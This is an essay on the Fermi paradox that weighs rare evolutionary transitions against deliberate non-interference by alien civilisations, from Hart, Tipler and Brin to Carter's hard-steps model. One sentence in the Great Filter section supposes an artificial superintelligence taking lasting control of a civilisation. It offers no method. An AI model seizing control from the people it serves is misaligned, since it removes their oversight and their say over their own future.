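# The Fermi Paradox: Rare Transitions to Advanced Intelligence or Deliberate Non-Interference

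## The missing civilisations and the two answers

The Fermi paradox is the tension between reasons to expect other technological civilisations and the lack of any evidence of them. A technological civilisation is any society or machine system whose technology an observer elsewhere could in principle detect. The Galaxy has about 100 billion stars, planets are common around them, physics and chemistry appear to be the same everywhere, and life began early in the Earth's history. Technology has also had plenty of time to evolve elsewhere. Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, puts the average age of the Galaxy's rocky planets at about 7 billion years. If technology usually takes as long to evolve as it did here, the average civilisation would have arisen about 2.5 billion years before ours. Yet nobody has confirmed a signal, an artefact or a visit.

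Two of the many explanations for the Fermi paradox are opposed. According to the rarity account, we see nothing because some step towards an expanding civilisation almost never succeeds. The non-interference account is that advanced civilisations exist near enough to reach us but choose not to intervene or show themselves.

### Fermi's question and its name

The physicist Enrico Fermi raised the question over lunch at Los Alamos, probably in the summer of 1950. Eric Jones's *Where Is Everybody?* (1985) collects letters from the three colleagues who ate with Fermi. Emil Konopinski remembered that on the walk to lunch they discussed flying saucers and a *New Yorker* cartoon that blamed little green men for the city's missing trash cans. Edward Teller remembered that the conversation had moved on when Fermi suddenly asked, "Where is everybody?", and that everyone laughed because they knew he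 meant extraterrestrials. Herbert York recalled that Fermi went through the probabilities of earthlike planets, life, humans and lasting technology, and concluded that visitors ought to have come long ago and many times over. York thought Fermi then suggested that they had not come because interstellar flight is impossible or never worth the effort, or because civilisations die too soon, but York was hazy about these reasons and told Jones to discount them.

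The argument predates Fermi's lunch conversation. Prantzos (2013), in *A joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox*, traces it to a French dialogue of 1686 by Bernard de Fontenelle, in which a marchioness objects that if the Moon had inhabitants, they would already have come to us. Tsiolkovsky (1933), the Russian pioneer of spaceflight theory, gave a fuller version in his essay *Planets are inhabited by living creatures*. He addressed two objections to his belief in populated worlds, that their inhabitants would have visited us and that they would have given some sign. He replied that the time for visits had not come, just as Australians and Americans had waited millennia for Europeans to arrive. He thought our instruments were too weak to detect signs, and he doubted that higher beings would see any good in announcing themselves to a species that might respond with massacres.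 "We do not go on a visit to wolves, venomous snakes or gorillas," he wrote. Finney, Lytkin and Finney (2000), in *Tsiolkovsky and extraterrestrial intelligence*, also find a more hopeful motive in his writings, that the aliens leave us alone so that we may develop into something new that would enrich their own finished form of life. Lytkin et al. (1995), in *Tsiolkovsky, Russian Cosmism and Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, report that his late philosophical works had only recently become available for study.

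Some writers reject the name "Fermi paradox". Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, found no printed use of the phrase before 1977, two years after Michael Hart argued that extraterrestrials do not exist because they are not here. Gray attributes the argument to Hart and to Frank Tipler, who extended it, and holds that Fermi doubted only the feasibility of interstellar travel. Gray also feared that Fermi's authority was lending undue weight to an argument with practical consequences. Senator William Proxmire cited Tipler when he cut off NASA's funds for the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) in 1981.

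Gray has a good case on priority of publication. His reading of Fermi is shakier, because it relies on the part of York's letter that York told Jones to discount. Gray's extract also leaves out the preceding sentence, which concludes that visitors should have come many times over, and this is very nearly the paradox. In *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem*, Ćirković (2016) replies that none of this matters much, since astronomers study planetary nebulae even though they have nothing to do with planets. He restates the problem as the "Great Silence", the absence of any detectable trace of others anywhere we can observe. That version does not depend on interstellar travel.

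### How many now, and how many ever

In 1961 the American astronomer Frank Drake wrote down an equation for the number of civilisations, N, whose radio signals might be crossing the Galaxy:

N = R × fₚ × nₑ × fₗ × fᵢ × fₜ × L

Here R is the number of stars that form each year, fₚ the fraction of them with planets, and nₑ the number of suitable planets in each such system. The next three factors are the fraction of those planets on which life develops (fₗ), the fraction of planets with life that produce intelligence (fᵢ), and the fraction of those that produce technology (fₜ). L is the average number of years a civilisation transmits.

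The first six factors multiply to a birth rate, P, in new civilisations per year. Prantzos points out that the equation then has the same form as the equation for radioactive decay in a steady state. Each year P civilisations appear and N/L disappear, and the total settles where the two balance, at N = P × L. Astronomers can estimate the early factors. Prantzos takes ten new stars a year, supposes that one in ten has a suitable mass and that 13 per cent of those have suitable planets, and arrives at roughly one habitable planet every ten years, which he regards as an upper limit. The biological and social factors remain unknown, so published estimates of N have ranged from under a hundred to two million.

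Crawford uses an extremely optimistic case to separate the number of civilisations that exist now from the number that have ever existed. If all six factors are set to one, a new civilisation appears every year. If each lasts 1,000 years, 1,000 exist now, or about one for every hundred million stars. Neighbours would be thousands of light years apart, and a question and its answer would take longer than either civilisation lasts, so radio silence would not be surprising. But the Galaxy is about 10 billion years old, so at one new civilisation a year, about 10¹⁰ would have existed by now, enough for one star in ten to have had one.

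The ratio of civilisations that have ever lived to those alive now is the Galaxy's age divided by L, which is ten million in this example. The birth rate does not affect that ratio. At Prantzos's limit of 0.1 habitable planets a year, if only one such planet in a million ever produces a civilisation, a new one appears every ten million years. The Galaxy would then almost certainly have no civilisations at any given moment, even though a thousand would have existed over its history.

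Which number matters depends on the kind of evidence. A radio search can find only civilisations whose signals are reaching us now. Settlements and machinery may outlast their builders, and evidence of interference can survive on a planet for billions of years. Crawford uses the Earth as an example, arguing that if anyone had ever appropriated it for their own purposes, we would not be here with our evolutionary history intact.

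### The time to cross the Galaxy

The argument also depends on a civilisation having had enough time to spread among the stars. If the Galaxy is 100,000 light years across and settlement advances at one per cent of the speed of light, the crossing takes 100,000 ÷ 0.01 = 10⁷ years. That is about a thousandth of the Galaxy's age, and a civilisation with a lead of 2.5 billion years could have made the crossing 250 times.

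The frontier advances at one per cent of light speed, including stops, so the ships themselves must go faster. Prantzos works through a version in which settlers travel only to stars with habitable planets, about 31 light years apart on average. A ship at 15 per cent of light speed makes that trip in 206 years. At the frontier's pace, each hop may take about 3,100 years in all, which leaves a new colony some 2,900 years to establish itself before it sends anyone further. An average of 1.1 or 1.2 ships per colony is enough to keep the frontier moving. Prantzos assumes a smaller disc, about 78,000 light years across, and starts near its centre, so his frontier has only the radius to cover and finishes in 4 million years. At a tenth of that pace it needs 40 million years, still less than half a per cent of the Galaxy's age.

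These times assume an expansion that never stalls. Prantzos notes that some other models give much longer times, and that Keith Wiley found none of the assumptions strong enough to make the results robust. Jeremiah Ostriker and Edwin Turner argued in 1986 that expanding civilisations would hinder one another and leave parts of the Galaxy, perhaps including ours, unoccupied for long periods. Even so, the calculations rule out the simplest explanation, that no civilisation has had enough time to spread across the Galaxy.

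### Where the two accounts part

Prantzos sets out the reasoning behind the paradox as four premises:

1. Ours is not the only technological civilisation in the Galaxy.
2. Ours is typical: neither the first nor the most advanced, and not alone in wanting to explore.
3. Interstellar travel is feasible for civilisations slightly ahead of us, and some have begun to colonise.
4. Colonising the Galaxy takes a small fraction of its age.

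If all four assumptions hold, other civilisations should be here. According to the rarity account, they do not exist or never got as far as colonising. The non-interference account is compatible with all four assumptions, but not with the further, unstated assumption that visitors would have let us notice them or would have used the Earth.

"Rare transition" can mean several things. The simplest is that life, complex cells or technological intelligence almost never arises, so the birth rate P is tiny and few civilisations have ever existed. The other readings do not reduce that number.

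Alternatively, civilisations often reach some dangerous stage but seldom survive it, in which case L is short while P may be large. For this to explain their absence, the danger must destroy virtually every civilisation. In Crawford's example, 10 billion civilisations have come and gone. If one in a million outlived the danger and spread, there would have been ten thousand survivors, any one of which had time to fill the Galaxy.

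A third possibility is that the transition rarely leads to expansion. Civilisations might be numerous and long-lived but stay at home because travel is too hard or they do not want to go. The Drake equation has no factor for expansion. This possibility is the most encouraging for radio astronomers, since it leaves living civilisations to detect, but it faces the same objection that a single exception can settle the whole galaxy.

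The "Great Filter" is Robin Hanson's name for whatever makes the path from dead matter to a visibly expanding civilisation so improbable, and it covers all three possibilities. A takeover by superintelligence, in which an artificial system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every cognitive task gains lasting control of a civilisation, could account for any of them. Few civilisations may ever build such a system, it may destroy those that do, or it may take control and then not expand.

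### Motives for silence

Civilisations that exist and stay out of sight might do so on principle, out of fear, or because they do not care. Only the first motive fits the non-interference account in the strict sense. Tsiolkovsky's higher beings hold back for our sake, or for the sake of what we might become. In John Ball's "zoo hypothesis" of 1973, they set the Earth aside and watch it. To maintain such a reserve, they must stay away, conceal themselves and keep other parties out.

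The dark forest hypothesis, named after Liu Cixin's 2008 novel, holds that the safe course for a civilisation is to stay hidden and destroy any other it finds, because it cannot be sure of a stranger's intentions and one that is weak today may be dangerous tomorrow. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) examines the case for striking when nobody knows who else is nearby. In one example, a civilisation has located a neighbour that is certain to attack it at every later step. If no third party is involved, striking gives an expected survival of 2.63 time steps out of three, against 1.91 for neither striking nor collaborating. Striking is the better choice regardless of the civilisation's other beliefs only if it puts the chance that some unseen party will act at 0.445 or less. With two hundred later steps instead of two, that limit drops to 0.039. The case for striking first is therefore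 fragile in a crowded galaxy. Hiding is easier to defend, because the argument for it requires only that a few neighbours would strike regardless.

Indifference is a mundane explanation that requires no policy. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) favours such explanations, on the view that the most mundane physically feasible one is the most likely to be correct. But a civilisation indifferent to us would have no reason to hide from us. Its silence would need another cause, such as distance or modest technology, and only luck would have kept it off the Earth.

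*Too Damned Quiet?* (2011) discusses Beatriz Gato-Rivera's "Undetectability Conjecture", according to which all advanced civilisations deliberately remain inconspicuous. From the outside, such a policy would look the same whether it came from principle or from fear.

### When silence counts as evidence

Silence favours one account over another only if the two give it different probabilities. In the odds form of Bayes' theorem:

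odds of rarity to hiding, after = odds before × (probability of silence if rare ÷ probability of silence if hidden)

*Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity?* (2011) mentions the extreme case of perfect concealment, in which aliens surround the Earth with a virtual planetarium that makes the universe look empty. We would then be certain to observe silence if they exist and almost certain to if nobody does, so the likelihood ratio is about one and the silence leaves the odds about the same. Preferring rarity to a perfect zoo therefore requires other grounds, such as how plausible the zoo was to begin with.

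If concealment is imperfect and each of a hundred civilisations has an independent 99 per cent chance of leaving no sign that we would have noticed, the chance that all of them stay hidden is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Silence is then about 2.7 times as probable under rarity as under non-interference. With a thousand civilisations, the chance that all stay hidden falls to about 0.00004. These figures are invented, but they show why the non-interference answer depends so much on uniformity of motive, the assumption that every civilisation able to reach us keeps the same rule. If a single authority enforces the rule, the chances are not independent and this calculation no longer applies.

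Gray objects that astronomers have searched only a small part of the radio spectrum, so the lack of a signal is weak evidence even against civilisations that make no effort to hide. The fact that nobody has settled Earth in 4.5 billion years is much stronger evidence against numerous expanding civilisations nearby. But it does little to distinguish rarity from a well-kept reserve, and some discoveries would not help either. If telescopes found rich biospheres on many planets but no technology on any of them, Crawford writes, that might hint at hidden civilisations, or it might mean that the step from complex life to technology almost never happens.

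## 1973 to 1983: the first statements of both answers

In the early 1970s most astronomers who wrote about extraterrestrial intelligence expected it to be common and discussed how to pick up its signals. The non-interference account first appeared in a scientific journal in 1973, as a reply to them. The rarity account followed in 1975, in opposition to both positions. Much of the argument over the next eight years was about whether any motive could hold back every civilisation in a galaxy.

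### A reserve nobody inside could detect

John Ball, a Harvard astrophysicist, published *The Zoo Hypothesis* in the journal *Icarus* in 1973. He assumed that life arises and evolves wherever conditions allow, and that many places allow it. Intelligent life might then be almost everywhere, so it was odd that none had interacted with us. According to Universe Today, Ball addressed three beliefs common among SETI researchers: other intelligent species exist in the Galaxy, they are older and more advanced than we are, and they want contact. He accepted the first two but denied that they want contact. In a passage quoted by IFLScience, he called his idea "the antithesis" of the popular one that "they" are trying to talk to us.

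The expectation that other civilisations are far ahead of us follows from the Galaxy's age. If long-lived civilisations have arisen at random times over the past billion years, only about one in a thousand is less than a million years ahead of us. But if civilisations typically collapse within a few thousand years, most of those alive today are young, and few could run a reserve around another civilisation's star.

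Ball allowed for several kinds of reserve. In a wilderness area the owners merely keep out, while in a zoo they also watch. He also considered a laboratory. HowStuffWorks' *The Zoo Hypothesis* explains that in this version the aliens do not talk to us because we are part of their experiment. Ball called this version morbid and grotesque. It also fits non-interference least well, since experimenters usually do something to their subjects.

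Ball predicted that "we shall never find them because they do not want to be found", and that they have the technology to make sure of it (quoted in Nielsen, 2015, *The Zoo Hypothesis as Thought Experiment*). Finding them would therefore count against the hypothesis, but continued silence could not confirm it. Ball nevertheless believed that deliberate avoidance was the only way to understand the silence. That conclusion depends heavily on his premise that life is common, which his critics did not accept.

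### A motive for every civilisation at every time

Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, started by observing that no intelligent beings from space are on Earth now. He called this "Fact A" and complained that many scientists disregarded it because it was not a measurement. He sorted the rival explanations of Fact A into four classes: space travel is infeasible, aliens have chosen not to come, they have not had time to come, or they came and did not stay. If all four fail, he argued, we are very probably the only intelligent beings in the Galaxy.

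Hart answered the claim that interstellar travel is infeasible with a calculation. A ship of mass M moving at a tenth of the speed of light, c, has a kinetic energy of about 0.005Mc². Fusing a mass F of hydrogen into helium releases about 0.007Fc², and Hart assumed that a third of this becomes the ship's kinetic energy. Equating the two gives F = 2.14M, so the ship and its fuel together have a mass of 3.14M. The ship must also carry fuel for slowing down, which multiplies the total by 3.14 again, to 9.88M, so it sets out with about nine times its own mass in fuel. At 0.09c, it needs only 6.5 times its own mass. A trip to Sirius at a tenth of light speed takes 88 years, and Hart thought that suspended animation, longer lifespans, robot crews or ships that house several generations could each make such a long trip possible.

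He thought it would take a remarkable coincidence for nobody to have had time to reach us. He put the time needed at under 2 million years and the age of the Galaxy at 10 billion, or 5,000 such periods. If others exist and are still on their way, the first starfaring species took about 5,000 periods to appear and we followed it within one. A recent visit by ancient astronauts would be an even greater coincidence. If they reached us as soon as they could, and did so in the last 5,000 years, they arrived within 1/400 of a period of our own space age. A visit 50 million years ago would involve no coincidence, but it would not explain why nobody else has come and stayed since.

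Explanations by choice were harder to refute one at a time, because people had proposed so many. Hart listed spiritual contemplation, nuclear self-destruction and Ball's zoo, and looked for a weakness they shared. Suppose the inhabitants of a planet orbiting Vega stayed at home in 600,000 BC because they cared only for contemplation. Their descendants might feel differently a thousand years later, or a thousand years after that. Even if the Vegans never changed, that would not explain why nobody came from Procyon, Sirius or Altair. A motive accounts for Fact A only if it applies to every civilisation in the Galaxy, at every stage after it acquires space travel. Hart added that a mechanism effective 90 per cent of the time would not be enough.

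This is the first statement of the objection from uniformity of motive, and it is stronger against the contemplation explanation than against the zoo. Contemplation keeps home only the civilisations that practise it, whereas a guarded reserve can also keep out civilisations that do not agree with its rule. The guard would still have to enforce that rule for as long as starfaring civilisations had existed, perhaps billions of years, without changing its mind or being defeated. Hart did not distinguish between a rule that every civilisation happens to share and a rule that one of them enforces. The results of later simulations of a galaxy-wide rule depend on that difference.

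Hart also objected that nobody had proposed a test of the zoo hypothesis or any other sociological explanation, so accepting one would mean abandoning the scientific approach. His own conclusion is not much better on this score. A confirmed signal would refute both his conclusion and Ball's, and Hart admitted that he did not know why we should be first. He left the cause to future work on biochemistry, planet formation and atmospheres, and Brandon Carter's 1983 model of improbable evolutionary steps later offered one. Hart still thought an extensive radio search was probably a waste of time and money, and he predicted that our descendants would occupy most of the Galaxy's habitable planets.

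### Rarity or a preserved region

David Viewing published his version of the problem in the same year. Crawford credits him as the first to state explicitly the paradox behind Fermi's question. Viewing wrote that all our logic and all our "anti-isocentrism", our refusal to think ourselves special, assure us that "they must be there. And yet we do not see them." To resolve this, he suggested that either intelligent life is much rarer than people commonly believe, or our planet lies in a volume of space that someone has preserved in a "natural" state.

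Viewing thus kept the possibility of a preserved region, which Hart had rejected along with the explanations that civilisations turn to contemplation or destroy themselves in nuclear war. There is a case for treating it separately, because self-destruction has to happen to every civilisation, whereas a preserved region needs only one to maintain it. The region could also have been small. Astronomers had searched so little of the sky by 1975 that a reserve no bigger than the Solar System would have explained most of what they had failed to see.

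### Machines that copy themselves

Hart's colonists were mostly living beings, who have limited lifespans and need a reason to travel. In *Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist*, the physicist Frank Tipler (1980) replaced them with self-replicating probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from local material and send them on. Tipler did not originate the idea, which *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* traces to informal speculation in 1978 and 1979. It credits Robert Freitas with the first quantitative engineering study, in 1979 and 1980. Freitas designed a 450-tonne robotic factory that would grow to full capacity after landing.

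The argument goes as follows:

1. Any civilisation with advanced technology will eventually be able to build a machine that can make a wide range of things from raw materials, including itself.
2. It sends such a machine to a nearby star, where the machine mines asteroids and moons and builds copies.
3. The copies leave for other stars and do the same. The builders pay only for the first launch.
4. Probes reach every part of the Galaxy in a small fraction of its age.
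5. One civilisation is enough to start the process, and it need not survive, because the probes carry on without it.
6. There are no such probes in the Solar System, so no such civilisation has existed.

Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, calculates that if each probe makes two copies and continues to operate, the population roughly triples each generation and reaches 424 billion after 24 generations, or several probes for every star. Travel takes up nearly all the time. Universe Today's *Why would an alien civilization send out Von Neumann probes* gives Tipler's estimate as about 300 million years, the time needed to cross 100,000 light years at 100 kilometres a second. Hart's ships were 300 times faster, so Tipler's argument does not depend on advanced propulsion.

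Tipler's argument improves on Hart's mainly by not requiring the probe builders to survive. A civilisation that launches a probe and then destroys itself leaves the probe behind, so self-destruction can explain the silence only if it nearly always comes before the first launch. But Tipler's observation is weaker than Hart's, because a dormant machine in the asteroid belt would be easier to miss than a colony on Earth. Freitas pointed out in 1983 that nobody had mapped the Solar System finely enough to exclude such a machine.

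*Physics Today* published a short version of Tipler's argument in April 1981 and a batch of letters about it the following March. Preuss and Bolin, in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, were pleased that someone had finally challenged the claim that countless civilisations exist. Most of the other letters attacked Tipler's reasoning. Frank Drake thought Tipler's basic weakness was a readiness "to assume the possible to be the inevitable". A probe with its mining and manufacturing equipment would weigh hundreds of tons, and Drake doubted that anyone would pay for one that might or might not produce a result in 100,000 years. To get results within about a century, the probe would have to travel at a tenth of light speed. Drake estimated that this would take 10²² joules, or all the energy the United States produced in 100 years, and thought a civilisation would sooner use it to improve its own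 planet.

The energy needed for interstellar travel is less of an obstacle than it looks. A civilisation that captured a billionth of the output of a star like the Sun, roughly twice the sunlight that falls on the Earth, would collect 10²² joules in about seven hours. Drake's case then rests on the claim that nobody would want to make the journey, and Hart's objection to the contemplation explanation applies equally to that claim.

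The astrophysicist Jonathan Katz objected instead that the only self-reproducing machines we know of are living things, and that there is no evidence that anyone can build a machine that turns rocks into rockets. This is a better objection because it doesn't depend on aliens agreeing with one another. If such machines are impossible, no civilization can build them. Katz's objection would undercut Tipler's argument against a crowded Galaxy but not Hart's, since Hart's colonists could be living things. Ellery believes that the technical obstacles are falling and cites the electric motors that his group has 3D-printed. However, he is an engineer in the field and an advocate of Tipler's conclusion, and a motor is far simpler than a factory that can copy itself.

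In another letter, Henriette, John and Miroslav Nadj predicted that copying errors would eventually leave the probes unable to recognise one another, and that they would then cannibalise each other for parts. Ellery answers that error-correcting codes, which store redundant information so that a machine can detect and repair mistakes, could keep the copies accurate over the two dozen generations required.

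Leonard Ornstein, a professor of pathology, supported Tipler with an argument that did not depend on probes. He argued that the physicists who expected intelligence everywhere had misunderstood evolution. Natural selection has acted on only a tiny sample of the possible genetic messages, so many of the traits it has produced may be unique in the universe. Optimists cited the camera-like eyes of octopuses and vertebrates as evidence that evolution repeatedly finds the same solutions. Ornstein replied that both lines might have inherited a simple eye from a common ancestor, and proposed comparing protein and gene sequences to find out. His own guesses, which he called somewhat facetious, cut the chance of detecting another civilisation by a factor of a trillion. That figure is not evidence, but he did offer the kind of biological cause that Hart's paper lacked.

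### Would a prudent civilisation build them?

*Extraterrestrial intelligence*, Tipler's (1982) published reply to the letters, divided the criticisms into technical ones and ones about the sociology of aliens. Carl Sagan and William Newman made both kinds. As Drake summarises it, their 1981 paper argued that settlement spreads through a galaxy like a diffusing gas, so the frontier moves much more slowly than the ships, and filling the Galaxy takes about as long as the Galaxy has existed. This brought back the explanation that Hart had called a coincidence. The answer still relied on assumptions about motive, and Newman and Sagan themselves concluded that the solution "depends powerfully on the politics and ethics of advanced societies", a sentence that Ćirković (2009) quotes with some disappointment in *Fermi's Paradox*.

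Slow diffusion also doesn't answer Tipler's argument, because a probe can leave as soon as it has built a copy, while settlers may wait for their colony to fill up before they move on. So in 1983 Sagan and Newman, who called Tipler's approach solipsist, argued separately that prudent civilisations would not build such probes because they are too dangerous.

The danger comes from the same exponential growth that lets builders produce many probes with little effort. If the number of Freitas's 450-tonne factories tripled every generation unchecked, their total mass would equal that of all the Galaxy's stars after about 75 generations. They would run out of accessible material, including their builders' own planets, long before that.

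Prudence is a more promising motive than contemplation, since the danger is the same for everyone and any intelligent species could work it out. But Sagan and Newman's reply still requires every civilisation to show restraint. If there are 10,000 civilisations, as in Hart's figure, and each decides independently, then for even an even chance that none ever builds a probe, each can have no more than about a 7 in 100,000 chance of building one. If there are only five, and each has a 90 per cent chance of abstaining for good, the chance that all do is 59 per cent. The reply can therefore work for a Galaxy with a few civilisations, but not for the crowded one that Sagan favoured.

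A civilisation that can reliably limit how often its probes copy themselves has little reason to fear building them. Ellery thinks this can be done by fixing the software and capping the number of replications, and he lists several reasons to build the probes, such as scouting before migration or insurance against a planetary disaster. If nobody can limit the copying, abstaining protects no one, because a single careless civilisation will fill the Galaxy with its machines anyway.

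Sagan and Newman's position would be easier to defend if careful civilisations policed the careless ones. But to catch a launch from any star, the police would have to be nearly everywhere, including near us, and they would have to remain unseen here. The argument then becomes a version of Ball's reserve, which also needs guards who never lapse.

Ellery describes the dispute as one between principles. Sagan expected others to exist because he began from the Copernican principle that nothing about us is special, while Tipler applied Occam's razor and took the simplest explanation for the absence of probes. Ellery grants that neither side clearly won, but he considers Sagan's counter-arguments weak and attributes their popularity to affection for Sagan.

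### Deadly probes and nursery worlds

By 1983 there were so many explanations of the silence that they needed to be put in order. In *The Great Silence*, David Brin (1983), then at the California Space Institute, organised them by extending the Drake equation. He added the speed at which a civilisation expands, how long each of its colonies survives, and a factor for contact and avoidance. Each explanation then becomes a claim that one of the factors is very small. A lecturer's digest of the paper, also called *The 'Great Silence'*, matches the explanations to the factors roughly as follows.

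| Factor | What it measures | Explanations that make it small |
|---|---|---|
| nₑ, fₗ, fᵢ | Suitable planets, life and intelligence | Life or intelligence seldom arises; space dwellers break up planets for materials |
| L | Lifetime of a civilisation on its home world | Self-destruction; exhausted resources; loss of interest in technology; attack by others' probes |
| v | Speed of expansion | Slow travel; long pauses between settlements |
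| L′ | Survival time of each colony | Settlers exhaust a world and then abandon it |
| A | Approach or avoidance | Quarantine; fear of being noticed; our own use of the wrong search methods |

How long colonies survive has a large effect on the number of inhabited systems. If colonies last, this number grows with the cube of the distance the settlers have reached, but if they die quickly, it grows with the square because only the outermost shell is alive. Once the settlers have filled the thickness of the Galaxy's disc, the short-lived colonies form a ring that moves outward, with only dead colonies inside it. A civilisation could then have spread past the Earth's neighbourhood long ago and left nobody there for us to hear.

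Brin also turned Hart's objection into a general rule, non-exclusiveness, which holds that diversity will prevail unless some mechanism enforces conformity. Ćirković interprets it as a preference for explanations with few independent causes. On that reading, universal nuclear suicide is a poor explanation because it has to happen separately in each civilisation, whereas a gamma-ray burst that sterilises a large part of the Galaxy is a single event. He thinks the zoo hypothesis also violates non-exclusiveness because it presumes large-scale cultural uniformity.

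In the conclusion reprinted in Science Frontiers' *The 'great silence'* (1984), Brin found only two hypotheses wholly consistent with both the observations and the rule, and he called both depressing. One was "Deadly Probes", in which perhaps one civilisation in 10,000 is paranoid and sends out self-replicating machines that destroy any species soon after it discovers radio. The Galaxy would then fall silent even if no other civilisation showed restraint or shared a motive. The hypothesis replaces Sagan and Newman's careless builder with a malicious one. Because we have been transmitting for about a century, it also requires that no such machine was close enough to have reached us yet.

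The other was "Ecological Holocaust", in which waves of settlers strip the worlds they occupy and suppress the native life, so that new intelligence can evolve only after a planet recovers. Brin even suggested that warring aliens might have caused the extinction at the end of the Cretaceous. Geologists now have good evidence for an asteroid impact, which would explain the extinction without aliens.

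His gentler alternative was that someone leaves young worlds alone so that they can develop. An early and long-lived species might have "instilled a tradition of respect for the hidden potential of life" in later species. The Great Silence would then be like the quiet of a nursery, where adults speak softly so as not to disturb a dreaming child. Elsewhere in the paper, Brin gives a practical reason to stay away. Civilisations that have moved permanently into space have little use for planets and might cherish those that could produce new intelligence.

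Unlike Ball's zoo, the nursery explains how the rule came to be shared. Later civilisations inherit it from the first, so it needs only one origin. The tradition still has to outlast its founders and persuade every new arrival over a very long time, whereas Hart's Vegans change their minds within a thousand years. Crawford, who suggests the name "nursery hypothesis", takes it to have been Brin's preferred explanation, but Brin was more guarded in the text. He did not count it among the hypotheses consistent with his own rule, and he introduced it by saying that he did not expect older species to be necessarily wiser than we are.

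## 1983 to 2025: the improbable steps of evolution

Hart had concluded that we are alone but could not explain why. The physicist Brandon Carter suggested a reason in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (1983). He argued from the age of the Earth and the lifetime of the Sun that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable. Carter assumed nothing about what civilisations want, so Hart's objection to explanations based on motive does not apply to his argument.

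### A coincidence of timescales

Evolution took about 4 billion years to produce us, and the Sun burns hydrogen steadily for about 10 billion. A star's lifetime depends on gravity and nuclear physics, and Carter saw no reason for the pace of evolution to be related to it. One of these times could have been a million times the other, yet they agree to within a factor of two or so.

Nobody knows how long intelligence typically takes to evolve. Carter compared that unknown time with the Sun's lifetime and considered three possibilities:

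1. It is much shorter. Intelligence should then have appeared while the Sun was young, and Carter found it hard to think of anything that would have held it up.
2. It is about the same. This fits the facts, but only by a fluke. If the typical time could lie anywhere across twenty powers of ten, the chance that it falls within a factor of two of the Sun's lifetime is about 3 per cent.
3. It is much longer. Most planets then never produce observers. The few that do must manage it before their star fails, and since very early successes are rarer still, they usually manage it a good way through the star's life.

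Carter chose the third, because it leads us to expect the coincidence. His reasoning relies on a selection effect, which he illustrated with a barn that is losing wheat to either mice or rats. Catching a mouse first is no evidence against rats if the trap is too small to hold a rat. Similarly, we can infer little about how common life is from its existence on Earth, since we could only have found ourselves on a planet where it had arisen. But our existence doesn't fix the date at which we arose, so we can still learn from the date.

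Natural selection can act quickly. Carter calculated that a breeding advantage of about 1 per cent can produce major changes in a few thousand generations. If selection had steadily favoured the traits that led to humans, we could have evolved tens of thousands of times sooner. But selection favours traits that are useful immediately, and surroundings keep changing, so it may take a very long time for conditions to favour a trait that a lineage will later need.

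### The arithmetic of hard steps

A hard step is an evolutionary transition whose expected waiting time is much longer than a planet stays habitable. Suppose that n such steps, with mean waiting times t₁ to tₙ, must happen in order within a habitable window of length T. Once a step becomes possible, its chance of happening in any short interval is the length of that interval divided by its mean waiting time. Because the waits are so long, this chance barely changes across the window, and every sequence of dates in the right order is about equally likely. Without the ordering, the chance of completing all the steps would be the product of T/t₁, T/t₂ and so on. Only one in n! of the possible orders is the right one, so:

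P ≈ Tⁿ ÷ (n! × t₁ × t₂ × … × tₙ)

Carter's version had no factor of n!, because he treated the steps as independent. *Is the Strong Anthropic Principle Too Weak?* objected that each step becomes possible only after the one before. Carter had already noted that requiring the steps to occur in order leaves the dependence on Tⁿ unchanged.

If a civilisation requires three evolutionary steps with mean waits of 100 billion years each, the chance of completing them all within 5 billion years is 5³ ÷ (6 × 100³), or about 2 in 100,000. At Prantzos's upper limit of one new habitable planet every ten years, the Galaxy has had about a billion such planets, and some 20,000 would have produced a civilisation. Reducing the expected number to one would require a mean wait of about 2.8 trillion years for each of the three steps, or about 120 billion years each if there were five.

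On planets where intelligence appears, the dates of the steps behave like n points dropped at random on a line of length T. The points cut the line into n + 1 pieces with the same average length, T/(n + 1). The last piece is the time left after intelligence appears, so n is roughly the time elapsed divided by the time left.

Carter thought that the Earth had about as much time ahead of it as behind it, which implies one or two hard steps (n). Later climate models shortened that future, because the Sun, as it brightens, will make the Earth uninhabitable for complex life long before it runs out of hydrogen. If the window is 5.5 billion years and 1 billion are left, dividing the first by the second gives n + 1 = 5.5, or four or five hard steps. Carter revised his own count in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). But the future may be longer. *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic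 Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (2025) defends estimates as high as 1.86 billion years, which would reduce n to two or three.

A single observed gap is weak evidence of how many hard steps there were. With only one, there is an 18 per cent chance that a billion years or less of the 5.5 billion would remain. With twelve, there is a 9 per cent chance that at least a billion would remain. Robin Hanson later used the number of hard steps, n, as an input to a model of expanding civilisations, which he defends in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*.

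The formula for the time left does not include the steps' mean waiting times. On planets where all the steps occur in time, a step with a mean wait of a trillion years takes no longer, on average, than one with a mean wait of 50 billion. The dates therefore allow a rough count of the hard steps but not an estimate of their difficulty, and the Galaxy's emptiness depends on that difficulty.

### Which steps, and how often they happened

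Carter suggested two candidates for the improbable steps, the origin of the genetic code and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development". He had expected dozens, because the fossil record seems to show steady progress, with a new advance about every 100 million years, but he decided that most were unnecessary. The placenta, for example, evolved only once, but he saw no obvious reason why egg-laying animals could not have built a civilisation.

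Later lists are longer. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024), Mills, Macalady and colleagues compared eight lists from 1983 to 2021 and took five candidate hard steps from them.

| Candidate step | Lists that include it (of eight) | Group that descends from it |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 8 | All known life |
| Photosynthesis that releases oxygen | 5 | Cyanobacteria |
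| Eukaryotic cells, which have a nucleus | 6 | Animals, plants, fungi and many single-celled organisms |
| Animal multicellularity | 4 | Animals |
| Human intelligence | 8 | *Homo sapiens* |

In 1986, John Barrow and Frank Tipler proposed the usual tests for such a step: it must have happened only once, intelligence must depend on it, and it must involve many genes. The last test is meant to exclude traits that arose more than once but survived in only one lineage. They argued that a lineage rarely loses a trait built from many genes without leaving traces in its descendants, so the absence of traces in other lineages suggests that the trait never arose there.

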